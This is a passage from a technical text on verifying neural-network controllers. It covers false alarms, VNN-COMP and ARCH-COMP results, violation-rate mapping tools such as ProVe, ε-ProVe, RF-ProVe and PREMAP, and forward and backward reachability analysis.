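The amount of computation needed to remove a false alarm depends on the safety margin, the distance between the true output and the limit. In the interval example, a margin of $m$ requires pieces no wider than $m$, so the interval from 1 to 2 must be split into at least $1/m$ pieces. Halving the margin doubles this minimum, and at a margin of zero no finite number of pieces is enough. For a given amount of computing time, the remaining false alarms are mostly where the controller is safe by a small margin. A controller that keeps well away from its limits therefore takes less computation to verify than one that is equally safe but runs close to them.

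The number of inputs matters even more. Suppose there are $d$ offsets, each between 1 and 2, and the output is the average of $d$ corrections like the one above. On a box of offsets, the interval bound on the output is 1 plus the average side length of the box. Proving that the output is at most 1.1 therefore requires boxes whose sides average at most 0.1, so each box has a volume of at most $0.1^d$. The whole region has a volume of 1, so it takes at least $10^d$ boxes to cover it. That is 100,000 boxes for five inputs, which a modern graphics processor can handle, but ten billion for ten inputs.

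Linear relaxation would prove this property at once, because each offset cancels. In a trained network, the terms rarely cancel completely, so the verifier has to remove the remaining slack by cutting the input region into smaller pieces. Tighter bounds reduce the number of cuts, but that number can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs, or with the number of ReLUs if the verifier splits those into active and inactive cases instead.

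### What the tools leave open

VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that began in 2020, gives an idea of how many questions current verifiers leave open. It accepts tools that are sound and complete, which its website calls "exact", and tools that are sound but incomplete, which it calls "over-approximative". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report on an edition with seven ranked tools. The organisers ran them on cloud computers of equal cost. Each instance consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track had 16 benchmarks (sets of related instances), each of which had received votes from at least half of the participants, and an extended track had nine more.

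A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, whether it proved the property or found a violation. It got nothing for an unknown, a crash or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer of either kind. Guessing "safe" instead of answering "unknown" raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. A missed violation scores 160 points below a correct answer and an unknown scores 10 below, so under these rules a miss is 16 times as bad as an unknown. Many users of safety-critical systems would want a much higher ratio.

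The organisers usually didn't know the right answer in advance. When tools gave different verdicts, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input that showed it. This rule is sensible, but a wrong "safe" verdict could still earn 10 points if no other tool found the violation.

Four of the benchmarks concern control. ACAS Xu contains the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied. In LinearizeNN, the tool must check whether the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images stays close to that of a simpler linear model. In cersyve, it must check a certificate, a function that marks out a safe set, over the entire state space of a control task. LSNC-ReLU is about whether a controller for a small quadrotor is stable. The table gives the share of instances each tool solved. A dash means the tool has no result for that benchmark.

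| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | nnenum | PyRAT | CORA | SobolBox | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.4% | 86.6% | 59.1% |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.3% |
| cersyve | 12 | 100% | 83.3% | – | 66.7% | 91.7% | 50% | 25% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 100% | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Where the tools fall short of 100% on these benchmarks, the shortfall is almost entirely "unknown" results. They gave only two wrong answers, one by SobolBox on ACAS Xu and one by CORA on cersyve. CORA earned 110 points for its 11 correct answers, but the 150-point penalty for its error reduced its score to −40.

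α,β-CROWN left nothing open on any of the four, although its developers proposed LSNC-ReLU themselves and no other tool has a result there. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2017, Reluplex had needed about 110 hours to prove a single property for 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. The choice of tool still makes a big difference, however. NNV left three quarters of the cersyve instances open, and an engineer who relied on it would have had to treat all of those as alarms.

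Across the regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or about 95%. The other 124 all come from four image benchmarks with between 784 and 9,408 inputs, while the control benchmarks have between two and six. This fits the argument about dimension, but the image networks are also much larger, and the proposers of two of these benchmarks had removed the instances that a simple bound could prove. A large number of inputs also does not always prevent a solution, since α,β-CROWN solved every instance of a malware benchmark with about 4,000 inputs.

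SobolBox takes the opposite approach and under-approximates the range of outputs. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and returns "safe" if the range it has found stays within the limits. The true outputs may go beyond that range, and the tool's developer describes its "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". By the competition's strict count, SobolBox gave 55 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples in the regular track, while no other tool gave more than five.

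The count depends heavily on how strictly the organisers judge a counterexample. Because of rounding, some inputs violated a property on one computer and narrowly satisfied it on another. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, SobolBox's count rose to 437. The change also affected NNV, whose methods include a statistical one with only probabilistic guarantees. Under the strict count, NNV came first on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 image instances, with 190 "safe" verdicts counted as correct and no penalties. But α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 violations on the same benchmark, so the two tools must have disagreed on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's verdicts counted as wrong, and its score on the benchmark fell from 1,900 to −1,140.

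Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain how the organisers changed this rule. A tolerance on the property can make a true property false, so two tools with opposite answers could both be right. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If it violates the property only within an output tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that returned "safe".

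The 2026 competition had 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck came second. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Two simpler entries correspond roughly to the earlier steps of the worked example. SuperSimple, which searches for violations and then uses linear bounds without cutting, came ninth. Agate, which uses intervals and cuts the input, came last, partly because a bug spoiled its counterexamples.

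These results cover individual networks, sometimes with the plant's equations built in, rather than a robot's whole journey. A sister competition examines networks in a closed loop with the machine they control, as Sasaki and colleagues note in the report on its 2026 edition.

### Alarms that are correct but irrelevant

Even a correct alarm can be useless if the property doesn't quite match what people care about. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). The usual property for these classifiers is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same label to every image within a small distance of a given one. For one handwritten 0, α,β-CROWN found a nearby image that the network labelled 6. This violated the property, but the altered digit looked like a 6, so an expert might not call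 it an error. Afzal and colleagues call such cases false positives, but they are not false alarms in the sense used so far, because the network does violate the property as written.

To estimate how common irrelevant violations are, Afzal and colleagues used a panel of other networks in place of an expert. They considered a label acceptable if about 30% of the panel assigned it. For one network trained on handwritten digits, α,β-CROWN found 695 violations, of which 48, or 6.9%, were irrelevant by this standard. For the other digit networks and distances, the share was between 2.8% and 8.8%.

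They then checked the panel's verdicts on the 695 violations by hand. Of the 48 that the panel had dismissed, 13 were real errors, and of the other 647, 44 were irrelevant. By these counts, 79 of the 695 violations (about 11%) were irrelevant, although the paper gives 12.86%.

They also tried a property that allowed the network to give any label the panel had accepted for the original image. The share of violations that were irrelevant fell to 3.2%, but the total number of violations only fell from 695 to 682. So in most cases where the verifier had found an irrelevant violation near an image, there was also a real one nearby, which it found once the property excluded the first.

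Properties of controllers can have the same problem. An engineer might require that a small change in the measured heading never changes the robot's steering command by more than five degrees. The network could break this rule in an empty corridor, where a sharper turn does no harm. A required distance from the pillar leaves less room for dispute about whether a violation matters, because it directly rules out a collision.

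Loosening a property can avoid irrelevant alarms, but loosening it too much lets real errors through. An engineer who trusted the panel and ignored the 48 violations it dismissed would have missed 13 real ones.

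## How much of the input space can be cleared

A verifier can return "falsified" for two networks on the same starting box even if one fails in only a sliver of the box and the other fails in half of it. An engineer choosing between the networks, or deciding where the robot may start, needs a map showing which parts of the box are safe.

A verifier can draw such a map by continuing to cut the box after it finds the first violation. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir et al., 2024) describes a tool called ProVe that does this. It uses branch and bound to clear the pieces it can prove safe and mark as unsafe those in which it can prove that every input violates the property. It stops cutting when the pieces reach a minimum size. The map must count every undecided piece as unsafe so that its only errors are false alarms.

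The minimum piece size causes false alarms of its own. Suppose two measurements describe the robot's situation, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the controller is safe exactly when they add up to at most 1. The safe region is then a triangle covering half of a square. If the smallest pieces have sides of 1/8, the triangle's slanted edge runs through eight of the 64 pieces. Each of these is only half safe, so even a perfect verifier would have to reject all eight. The check clears 28 pieces out of a safe area equal to 32, so its coverage is 87.5%. Halving the sides raises the coverage to 93.75% but leaves 16 undecided pieces along the edge.

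The number of undecided pieces along the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose the check cuts each of the box's $d$ sides into $N$ equal parts, and the boundary separates two opposite faces of the box. Each of the $N^{d-1}$ rows of pieces between those faces then contains at least one piece that the boundary crosses, so at least $N^{d-1}$ pieces remain undecided, and they take up at least $1/N$ of the box's volume. Reducing the undecided volume to 1% therefore requires $N$ to be at least 100, which leaves at least 100 undecided pieces with two inputs and 100 million with five. These false alarms lie close to real violations, where a cautious engineer may want a margin anyway.

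### Violation rate and safe rate

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, introduced two figures that summarise such a map. The *violation rate* is the share of the checked domain $D$ in which the controller violates the property, and the *safe rate* is the rest:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{vol}(D \setminus S)}{\text{vol}(D)}, \qquad \text{safe rate} = \frac{\text{vol}(D \cap S)}{\text{vol}(D)}$$

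A map that counts undecided pieces as unsafe overstates the violation rate and understates the safe rate. Coverage is the map's safe rate divided by the true safe rate. If the controller is safe in 80% of the domain and the map marks 76% as safe, the coverage is 95%.

These rates can show differences that ordinary performance scores miss. Corsi and colleagues tracked both while training a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map of its surroundings. The robot's safe rate dropped around training epoch 25,000, when its success rate was already high. The network was learning shorter paths that ran closer to the obstacles.

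Corsi and colleagues point out that neither rate is the probability of a violation in use, because a machine does not visit all states equally often. Suppose the robot in the corridor spends 99% of its time heading within one degree of straight ahead. That band is a tenth of the checked range of headings, but a fault inside it could affect nearly every run.

An agent can also have violations that ordinary testing misses. In their 2024 experiments, Corsi and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid without stepping into obstacles. Each agent had no collisions in 500 test episodes, or about 120,000 moves, but ProVe found violation rates of between 0.05% and 0.09%. If the moves had been spread evenly over the checked domain, each agent would have made about 60 to 108 bad ones. When the agents started close to the known violations, their collision rates rose to between 1.1% and 2.1%. For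 a simulated robot with a laser scanner, starting near the violations raised the collision rate from 1–2% to 17–23%.

A map of unsafe regions is valid only for the network it was made for. Corsi and colleagues found violations in one navigation network, then tested four others from starting points near those violations. The networks were trained in the same way but from different random starting weights. The four had collision rates of only 1–3% there, compared with 17–21% near their own violations. The unsafe regions also moved during training, even between snapshots taken 20 episodes apart. An engineer who retrains a controller to remove one unsafe region therefore has to remake the whole map.

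### Counting violations is harder than finding one

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study how hard it is to compute the violation rate exactly. They round inputs to a fixed number of decimals, so that there are finitely many, and define #DNN-Verification as counting the inputs that violate the property.

Their exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each piece contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If either answer is "no", the piece is settled. If both are "yes", the method halves the piece and repeats the checks. In their example, a small network with two inputs violates its property on 8,951 of 10,201 possible inputs, a violation rate of 87.7%. The count is exact only if the verifier is complete, because false alarms from an incomplete one can make it too high.

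Marzari and colleagues proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P contains the counting versions of NP problems, where the task is to find how many solutions exist rather than whether there is one. Anyone who can count the violations also knows whether there are any, so counting is at least as hard as ordinary verification, and probably much harder. The proof uses Katz and colleagues' method for turning logical formulas into networks. Each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast way to count violations would also count the formula's solutions quickly, which is a standard #P-complete problem. Drawing an exact map is at least as hard, since adding up the sizes of its unsafe regions gives the count.

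Exact counting is slow even for very small networks. For three networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. For networks with five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

Marzari and colleagues therefore also offer an estimate, CountingProVe. It samples some violations, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough for an exact count. After $s$ cuts, each violation has a $1/2^s$ chance of still being in the box, so multiplying the count by $2^s$ gives an estimate that is right on average, however uneven the cuts were. To be cautious, CountingProVe then divides the estimate by $2^\beta$ and takes the lowest result of $t$ runs. A single run exceeds the true rate with probability at most $2^{-\beta}$, so the lowest of $t$ runs does so with probability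 at most $2^{-\beta t}$. With their settings of $\beta = 0.02$ and $t = 350$, this is less than 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit on the violation rate.

For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe put the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. For networks that satisfy a property everywhere, its lower bound was zero and its upper bounds were between 2.2% and 2.9%, so it could not distinguish a network with no violations from one that fails on 2% of its inputs. It also doesn't show where the violations are, so an engineer still doesn't know which regions to avoid.

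### Clearing a region by sampling

In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) produce a map within seconds by using samples instead of proofs. Their tool, ε-ProVe, runs the network on $n$ random inputs from a region. It clears the region if all the inputs satisfy the property and rejects it if they all violate the property. If the results are mixed, it splits the region and samples each part again. It leaves out any region that is still mixed at the minimum size.

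Sampling is fast partly because it doesn't overestimate the output range on large input regions. In their earlier work, Corsi and colleagues compared it with Neurify, a sound verifier, on a network whose true output range was about 0.0091 wide. Neurify computed a range 11 wide, over a thousand times too large, and would have needed to split the input region many times to narrow it. Twenty samples gave a range of 0.0063, which is much closer but too narrow, and the researchers concede that such an underestimate is not acceptable for formal verification.

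The guarantee behind ε-ProVe goes back to a 1942 result by the statistician Wilks. Suppose less than a fraction $R$ of a region is safe. A random input from it then passes with a probability below $R$, and $n$ independent inputs all pass with a probability below $R^n$. If all $n$ do pass, the tool can therefore claim with confidence

$$1 - R^n$$

that at least a fraction $R$ of the region is safe. This holds for any network, whatever its size or structure.

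Marzari and colleagues set $R$ to 99.5% and took 3,500 samples per region. The chance of wrongly clearing a region that is less than 99.5% safe is then at most $0.995^{3500}$, or about 2.4 in 100 million. They wanted 99.9% confidence across all the regions together, which allows about 40,000 such tests.

The table shows some of their results. The true safe rate comes from an exact count for the two smallest networks and from an estimate based on a million random inputs for the others. The estimate takes less than a second but does not show where the safe regions are. Coverage is the ratio of the two rates.

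| Network | Inputs | Regions cleared | Safe rate on the map | True or estimated safe rate | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 99.2% | 0.4 s |
| Model_2_68 | 2 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% (exact) | 98.0% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation (MN_3) | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% (estimate) | 94.7% | 75.5 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (estimate) | 98.2% | 26.9 s |

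The exact count for the first network took 234 minutes. ε-ProVe was about 35,000 times faster and cleared more than 99% of the safe area. It still raises false alarms. On the ACAS Xu network, it left 2.53% of the domain uncleared, but only about 0.75% of the domain violates the property, so roughly 70% of the uncleared volume is safe.

### What a cleared region can hide

ε-ProVe can also miss violations, because its guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each cleared region to be unsafe. If a share $v$ of the region violates the property, all 3,500 samples miss it with probability $(1-v)^{3500}$.

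| Share of the region that violates the property | Chance that ε-ProVe clears the region |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0000024% |
| 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.02% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 70% |

The tool almost never clears a region with 0.5% violations, but it usually clears one with 0.01%. Taking more samples lets it detect lower violation rates, but no finite number brings $R$ to 100%. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-R)$, so with the same confidence per region, a limit of one part in a million would take about 17.5 million samples for every region.

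Marzari and colleagues tested how much their tool misses in practice. They ran an exact counting method on each of the 252 regions cleared for Model_2_68 and found violations in two, covering 0.031% of one and 0.0488% of the other. (They compare these figures with a limit of 0.05%, but $R = 99.5\%$ allows 0.5%.) Both regions were tiny, so together the violations cover only about five billionths of the domain, but a sound check would not have cleared either region.

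The guarantee is much weaker than this result. On the ACAS Xu network in the table, it would allow violations in the cleared regions to cover 0.49% of the domain, about two thirds of all violations. A tolerance of 0.5% can exceed the total violation rate of a well-trained controller. On another ACAS Xu network, violations make up only about 0.15% of the domain, so the guarantee would hold even if ε-ProVe cleared everything, though it actually cleared 99.62%.

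A sound verifier can remove these missed violations by checking every region that ε-ProVe clears. Marzari and colleagues did this for two networks on which ε-ProVe had cleared the whole domain as a single region, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed both results. If engineers accept only the confirmed regions, sampling only determines which regions the verifier checks, and an unlucky sample wastes computing time without causing a missed violation. But the proofs take up some of the time that sampling saved, and any region that the verifier cannot settle becomes a false alarm.

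### The promise of coverage

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage. Let $\varepsilon$ be the shortest side a piece may have. If the safe region consists of boxes whose sides are all at least $k\varepsilon$ long, their theorem says that ε-ProVe clears at least this share of it:

$$\left(\frac{k-2}{k}\right)^d$$

The loss occurs at the edges, where a box that does not line up with the grid of smallest pieces can lose up to one piece's width at each end of every side. These losses multiply as the number of inputs $d$ grows.

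| Shortest side of the safe boxes | 2 inputs | 5 inputs | 22 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 smallest pieces | 64% | 33% | 0.7% |
| 100 smallest pieces | 96% | 90% | 64% |

These are worst cases, and measured coverage on the navigation networks with 22 inputs was about 95%. The theorem also assumes that boxes can fill the safe region exactly. No finite number of upright boxes can fill the triangle in the example above, and the boundaries of ReLU networks are often slanted too. At best, the theorem applies to the part of the safe region that sufficiently large boxes can fill.

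$R$ must also be greater than $1 - \varepsilon^d$ to guard against false alarms in large regions. If all the samples from a region happen to violate the property, ε-ProVe marks the whole region as unsafe, including any small safe piece inside it. To make this unlikely, even the smallest piece, with a volume of $\varepsilon^d$, must be larger than the share $1-R$ that the samples may miss.

With $R$ at 99.5%, each piece must therefore fill more than 0.5% of the domain, so fewer than 200 pieces can fit. The run on Model_2_20 cleared 335, which broke this condition even though the model has only two inputs. One region that ε-ProVe cleared for Model_2_68 had an area of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$, and meeting the condition for pieces that small would take over 200 million samples per region. With 22 inputs, every side of the smallest piece would have to be longer than $0.005^{1/22}$, or about 79%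 of the domain's side, so the tool could not halve any side.

The limit on missed violations follows from $R^n$ alone, so it does not depend on this condition. But the theorem does not explain the good coverage in these experiments. The evidence for that coverage is the comparison with exact counts and random samples, which an engineer would have to repeat for a different network.

### Maps with proofs and maps without

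Sound tools have also become better at mapping which inputs satisfy a property. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes the property's preimage, meaning the set of all inputs for which the network's output satisfies it. Like α,β-CROWN, PREMAP puts linear bounds on the output and splits the input space where they are too loose. But it can keep the part of a piece where the linear bound already proves the property, instead of having to clear or reject the whole piece. This part can have slanted edges. In the triangle example, such a tool could follow the slanted edge directly, while ProVe has to approximate it with small squares.

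PREMAP adjusts its bounds to clear as much volume as possible, whereas an ordinary verifier makes them as tight as possible at the worst input. PREMAP uses samples only to decide where to cut, so a bad sample cannot cause a missed violation. It can also compute an over-approximation of the preimage, and every input outside it certainly violates the property.

With such a map, engineers can prove that a network gives the required output on at least a given share of the input space. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a network that assigns a car's position to one of four parking lots. The network might be required to choose the first lot for at least 90% of the positions in that lot. If the proven part of the preimage fills 90% of the lot, the property holds regardless of the network's outputs for the rest.

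Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, returned to sampling with a tool called RF-ProVe. It labels 20,000 random inputs according to whether they satisfy the property and trains a large number of shallow decision trees on them. Each tree cuts the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe collects those that contain only passing inputs. It then tests the boxes with

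$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln R}$$

samples each, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. This is the formula $R^n = \delta$ solved for $n$, and with $R = 99.5\%$ and $\delta = 0.001$ it gives about 1,380 samples. The test matters a lot. Without it, 3.4% to 3.5% of the cleared volume was wrong on two of the three control tasks on which they tried this, and with it the error was 0.3%.

RF-ProVe was compared with PREMAP and ε-ProVe on several networks, including ones for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system; Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing; and Dubins Rejoin, an aerospace control task. The target coverage was 90% on VCAS and Dubins Rejoin and 75% on Lunar Lander. The error is the share of the cleared volume that violates the property.

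| Task | Tool | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85 s |
| Lunar Lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| Lunar Lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
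| Dubins Rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS and Lunar Lander, PREMAP reached about the same coverage as the sampling tools in under a minute and a half, without any errors. An engineer who draws a map once, before deployment, has little reason to accept missed violations to save a minute. An exact method took 6,352 seconds on VCAS, so sampling looks much better when compared with exact methods than with a good sound tool. Sampling has a real advantage only on Dubins Rejoin, where PREMAP fell well short of the target and took ten times as long as RF-ProVe.

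RF-ProVe's statistical guarantee is weaker than it looks. Its 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, while ε-ProVe's sample size is set to give 99.9% confidence for all the boxes together. If RF-ProVe tested 1,000 boxes that were all just under 99.5% safe, about one would pass by luck. It also accepts a box without new samples if enough of the original 20,000 inputs already lie inside it. Those inputs were used to set the box's edges, so they are not an independent test of it.

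RF-ProVe's theorem on coverage contains the same factor as ε-ProVe's and does not fit the experiments either. With trees of the depth that Marzari and colleagues used, the theorem would require more than 1.4 million training inputs for a network with two inputs, and many more for larger networks. They also tried RF-ProVe on artificial data with up to 30 inputs, where coverage stayed above 75%, but they raised the permitted error to 5% for these tests.

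The threshold rule for weighing false alarms against missed violations can help decide whether RF-ProVe's extra coverage on Dubins Rejoin is worth its errors. Suppose the preimage, which actually marks where the network chooses particular actions, were a safe region with a volume of 1. PREMAP leaves 0.213 of it uncleared and misses no violations. RF-ProVe leaves only 0.099 uncleared but also clears about 0.0027 of unsafe volume. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm of the same volume, RF-ProVe's errors do about 13 times as much harm as PREMAP's. The two tools do equal harm when a miss is about 42 times as bad, so RF-ProVe's map is better only below that ratio.

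## Following the controller over time

A bound on one pass through the network shows which steering commands the robot can give from a box of positions. It does not show whether the robot hits the pillar, because that depends on a series of commands, each of which changes the network's next input. Reachability analysis follows this loop and computes the *reachable set* (all the states the robot can enter from the starting box) or an over-approximation of it.

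### One enclosure after another

Forward reachability begins with the set $X_0$ of starting states. The tool bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in this set. It then applies the plant's equations to those states and commands, encloses the results in a new set, and repeats:

$$U_k \supseteq \{N(x) : x \in X_{k-1}\}, \qquad X_k \supseteq \{P(x,u) : x \in X_{k-1},\ u \in U_k\}$$

After each step, the tool compares $X_k$ with the unsafe states. If they never overlap in $T$ steps, it clears the starting box for that long. Because the enclosures are over-approximations, the check cannot miss a violation at any of those steps, but slack in them can cause false alarms. (A careful tool also encloses the states between two commands, because the robot could clip the pillar in the tenth of a second before the next one.)

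The slack can grow quickly, because each enclosure is the starting point for the next. Suppose $x$ is the robot's offset from the middle of the corridor in metres, the network's command is $u = x$, and each step changes the offset to

$$x' = x - 0.5u$$

The robot then halves its offset at every step. If the offset starts between −1 and 1, the command is also between −1 and 1. But plain interval arithmetic treats the two as independent, so it allows an offset of 1 together with a command of −1, which gives a new offset of 1.5.

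| Step | True range of offsets | Interval computed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.125 | ±3.38 |
| 5 | ±0.031 | ±7.59 |

The computed interval is 243 times too wide after five steps. If the corridor's walls are two metres from the middle, the check raises a false alarm at the second step, although the robot is steering straight back to the middle.

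The error comes entirely from ignoring that a robot on the right always steers left. A tighter bound on the network would not help, since the command does range from −1 to 1.

### Keeping the enclosures tight

The tool can avoid this error by keeping the link between state and command. If it substitutes $u = x$ into the plant's equation, it gets $x' = 0.5x$, which is exact. For a real network, the tool would use linear bounds on the command. Suppose it can prove only that $u$ is within 0.1 of $x$. The new offset is within 0.05 of $0.5x$, so the interval is ±0.13 after five steps and settles at ±0.1. Even with a looser bound on the network than before, the result is much tighter because the loop shrinks old errors along with the offset.

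A tool can also lose information about how state variables, such as position and speed, are related if it encloses every new set in an upright box. Suppose the plant rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees at each step. The upright box around the rotated square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the square, and the tool rotates this larger box at the next step. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Some tools avoid this growth by using shapes that can tilt.

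Another remedy is a multi-step encoding, which combines the equations for several steps into one problem and bounds only the final state. The eight rotations then cancel out. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call this "symbolic" reachability in *Closing the Loop*, while "concrete" reachability makes a new box at every step. The symbolic problem grows with every step, so their tool, CLIPPER, uses concrete steps by default and switches to symbolic ones where the check fails.

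The third remedy is to split the starting set. With 100 equal pieces, even the naive calculation in the corridor gives about ±0.11 after five steps instead of ±7.59. But splitting only delays the compounding and, unlike keeping the link, doesn't remove its cause, so each piece still widens by half at every step. Keeping each piece's enclosure within 0.1 of its centre takes 76 pieces for five steps and more than 33,000 for twenty.

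CLIPPER can also split a set partway through the run, which is just as sound as splitting it at the start. With the same number of pieces, the final sets on two benchmarks were 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume than when CLIPPER split only the starting set, and the calculation took 15% to 25% longer.

### Which way each approximation has to err

A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe states to find the states from which the robot could reach them. Whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate this set depends on what the tool is being used to prove.

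Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so each step adds an unpredictable slip of up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The new offset is $0.5x$ plus the slip. From an offset of 0.4, the robot ends up between 0.1 and 0.3, so it may or may not land in the band within 0.2 metres of the middle. It *may* land there from any offset up to 0.6, but it *must* land there only from offsets up to 0.2.

If the band is a hole in the floor, the tool has to rule out every offset from which the robot could land in it. Over-approximating this set as ±0.7 causes only false alarms. If the band is instead a charging station that the robot is required to reach, the tool has to under-approximate the set of offsets from which the robot is certain to land there. Including all offsets up to 0.3 would be wrong, because the robot could slip to 0.25 and miss the station.

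| Claim | Set to compute | Safe approximation | The claim is proved if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot never enters the unsafe states | Forward from the start | Over | no enclosure touches the unsafe states |
| The robot never enters the unsafe states | Backward: states that may reach them | Over | the set does not touch the starting states |
| The robot always reaches the goal | Forward from the start | Over | some enclosure lies wholly inside the goal |
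| The robot always reaches the goal | Backward: states that must reach it | Under | the set contains all the starting states |

In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute both kinds of backward set. To find the states that may reach a target, their tool starts with the whole operating region and finds the smallest upright box that must contain them. It then repeats the calculation inside this box, where its bounds on the network and the plant are tighter, so the next box is smaller. On an aircraft attitude control benchmark, the result was over 2,900 times smaller in volume than an earlier method's and took less time to compute.

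To find states that must reach a target, the tool guesses a box of states and tests it with forward reachability. It accepts the box only if the over-approximated set of next states lies inside the target. The over-approximation can therefore make the tool reject a good box but never accept a bad one. In the version that usually found the largest boxes, random-looking samples guide the guess, but the box still has to pass this test.

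### Meeting in the middle

Under the FABRIC strategy, the tool checks a journey of $T$ steps by running $F$ steps forward from the start and $B$ steps backward from the target, with $F + B = T$. To prove that the robot avoids the pillar, it checks that no forward set touches the pillar and that the last one touches no backward set. To prove arrival at a goal, it checks that the last forward set lies inside the backward set of states that must reach the goal. A backward step takes more computation than a forward one, so at least three quarters of the steps in the experiments ran forward.

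Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with a forward-only method on three benchmarks, each with three sizes of network. The forward-only method can prove both claims in one run, while FABRIC needs two, so the table lists the total time for FABRIC's two runs.

| Benchmark (largest network) | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, both claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, a cart on a spring | 15 + 5 | 3.3 s | 25.6 s |
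| Unicycle, a simple car | 47 + 3 | 2,928 s | 793 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 s | 14,841 s |

Working backwards for three of the 50 steps made the Unicycle check 3.7 times as fast, but FABRIC was slower on the other two benchmarks. For attitude control, it still saved time if the engineer needed only the avoidance claim, which took 4,182 seconds to check. Combining backward and forward analysis is therefore worth trying on slow problems, but it is not a general improvement on forward analysis alone. Forward tools have also become faster. CLIPPER, which works only forwards, took 79 seconds on Unicycle, although with a different network.

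### How much the tools can prove

VNN-COMP's counterpart for networks in closed loops is a category of the yearly ARCH-COMP competition. Each benchmark specifies a trained network, the plant's equations, a box of starting states and a property. In 2025, five tools worked on 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, 2025). One tool, immrax, got different results from the others on two benchmarks because it modeled the network as reacting continuously rather than at fixed intervals. Two sound tools can therefore give different verdicts on what appears to be the same system, since each verdict applies to a particular model of it.

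The 2026 edition kept the same benchmarks and had four tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 instances for the tool CORA, which proved 14, found violations in seven and left two unknown. CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the property, CORA recomputes it with reachability analysis, because rounding in a simulation could produce a violation that isn't real.

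One of the 14 proofs is for a cart that balances a pole. CORA could verify this system only after reducing the starting box to 40% of its length in each of four dimensions, which leaves about 2.6% of its volume. The tick in the results table therefore does not cover the other 97%.

Even the full starting boxes are often tiny. In Unicycle, the box is 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in both heading and speed. Covering a region one unit wide in all four would take four million boxes. CORA takes eight seconds per box, so this would take about a year on one machine, assuming the other boxes take no longer.

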